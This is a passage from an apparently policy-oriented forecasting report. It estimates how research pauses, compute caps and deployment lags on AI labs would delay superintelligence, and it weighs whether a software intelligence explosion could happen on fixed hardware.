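| Research compute cut tenfold | 33 months | 15 months |
| Capability research stops for a year, then resumes at its usual share | 23 months | 5 months |

The last row depends on new chips continuing to arrive during the pause. When research resumes, the company has four times the compute and progresses twice as fast as it would have at the start, so it makes up seven of the 12 lost months. If the company paused because it ran out of money and no new chips arrived, it would lose the whole year.

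Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates, and much the same caution applies to the other models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of its parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The main inputs have these origins:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained from ten times the experiment compute | 2.5-fold | Interviews with AI researchers and a poll |
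| Research effort gained from 100 times the coding labour | about 2-fold | Estimate by the AI Futures Project |
| Weights on labour and research compute in Tadepalli's formula | 0.55 and 0.45 | Modelling choice |
| Response of research speed to compute in Gan's papers | Square root | Assumption |
| AI's contribution to research speed in Gan's papers | Grows 10-fold | Assumption |
| Time from automated coding to AI that beats top experts | 18 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
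| AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration | about 80% | Tentative judgement by METR |

The first, third and fourth rows agree fairly well, implying that a tenfold cut in experiments lowers research effort by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2. But this agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements would be, because none of the figures comes from an experiment in which researchers lost their compute.

### How far early delays compound

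Delays compound if each late model also delays the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has committed to delayed it by 37. The delay was only two to three times the wait because researchers kept using the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

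In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on the share of compute used for capability research with a deployment lag, which makes companies use older models for that research. The cap slows research immediately, while the main benefits of the lag come later. They rate the cap as similar or slightly better overall, and would combine the two if politics were no obstacle.

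Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027, with the rest going to customers, safety research and other uses. In their example of a company's accounts, capability research uses 64 percent before the cap, so it would lose about three quarters of its compute. They roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

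The formula for N gives a similar result if that period would otherwise begin in mid-2027. With the values used above, a cut from 64 to 15 percent makes progress about 3.1 times slower, so six months of progress would take about a year and a half. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that total compute has stopped growing and that the company has already adjusted to the cut.

### Can software improve on fixed hardware?

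If AI systems that do research can keep accelerating progress on existing chips, a cut in hardware spending delays rapid progress but doesn't prevent it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such acceleration is possible. Once AI can do the research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. The automated researchers' discoveries would make the next generation better and cheaper to run, so progress wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories.

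Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the ratio λ/β from the previous section, called r in this debate. If doubling the research input more than doubles efficiency, r is above 1 and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. For example, with β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last. If the first took four months, all the later ones would fit into the following 27 months, although physical limits would stop the process long before that. With r = 0.8, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last.

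Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 is almost at the threshold, but it counts growth in both researchers and compute. If hardware is fixed, only labour grows, and the ratio falls to about 0.3 with a third of the weight on labour, or just over 0.5 with the weight of 0.55 in Tadepalli's formula. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls this shortage of compute the best objection to such an explosion.

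Acceleration is still possible with a ratio below 1, because better algorithms make each AI researcher more skilled as well as cheaper to run. To reach the threshold, a doubling of efficiency would have to increase useful research labour nearly fourfold with the weight of 0.55, and about ninefold with a weight of one third. The first increase seems possible, but the second would require research taste to improve very quickly, which is the route to rapid acceleration that the AI Futures Model emphasises.

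Critics also argue that past measurements overstate r. Some algorithms help more at larger scale, so part of their measured benefit comes from later growth in training compute and would disappear if hardware were fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

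In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the old ones need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The second gain is 24 percent smaller on a logarithmic scale. The difference is small for most purposes, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, reversing the conclusion. More frequent comparisons would shrink the correction, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

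The acceleration at Anthropic has made the question more urgent but has not answered it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Naam (2026) argued the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, before METR released its findings. Anthropic's research compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so the company's record cannot show what automated researchers would achieve without new chips.

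Even if r is above 1, a cut in compute delays progress. It lowers research effort by the same factor at every stage, so each doubling of software efficiency takes longer by that factor. In the example with r = 1.2, all the doublings together took 31 months. If a tenfold cut in compute lowered research effort 3.5-fold, they would take about nine years.
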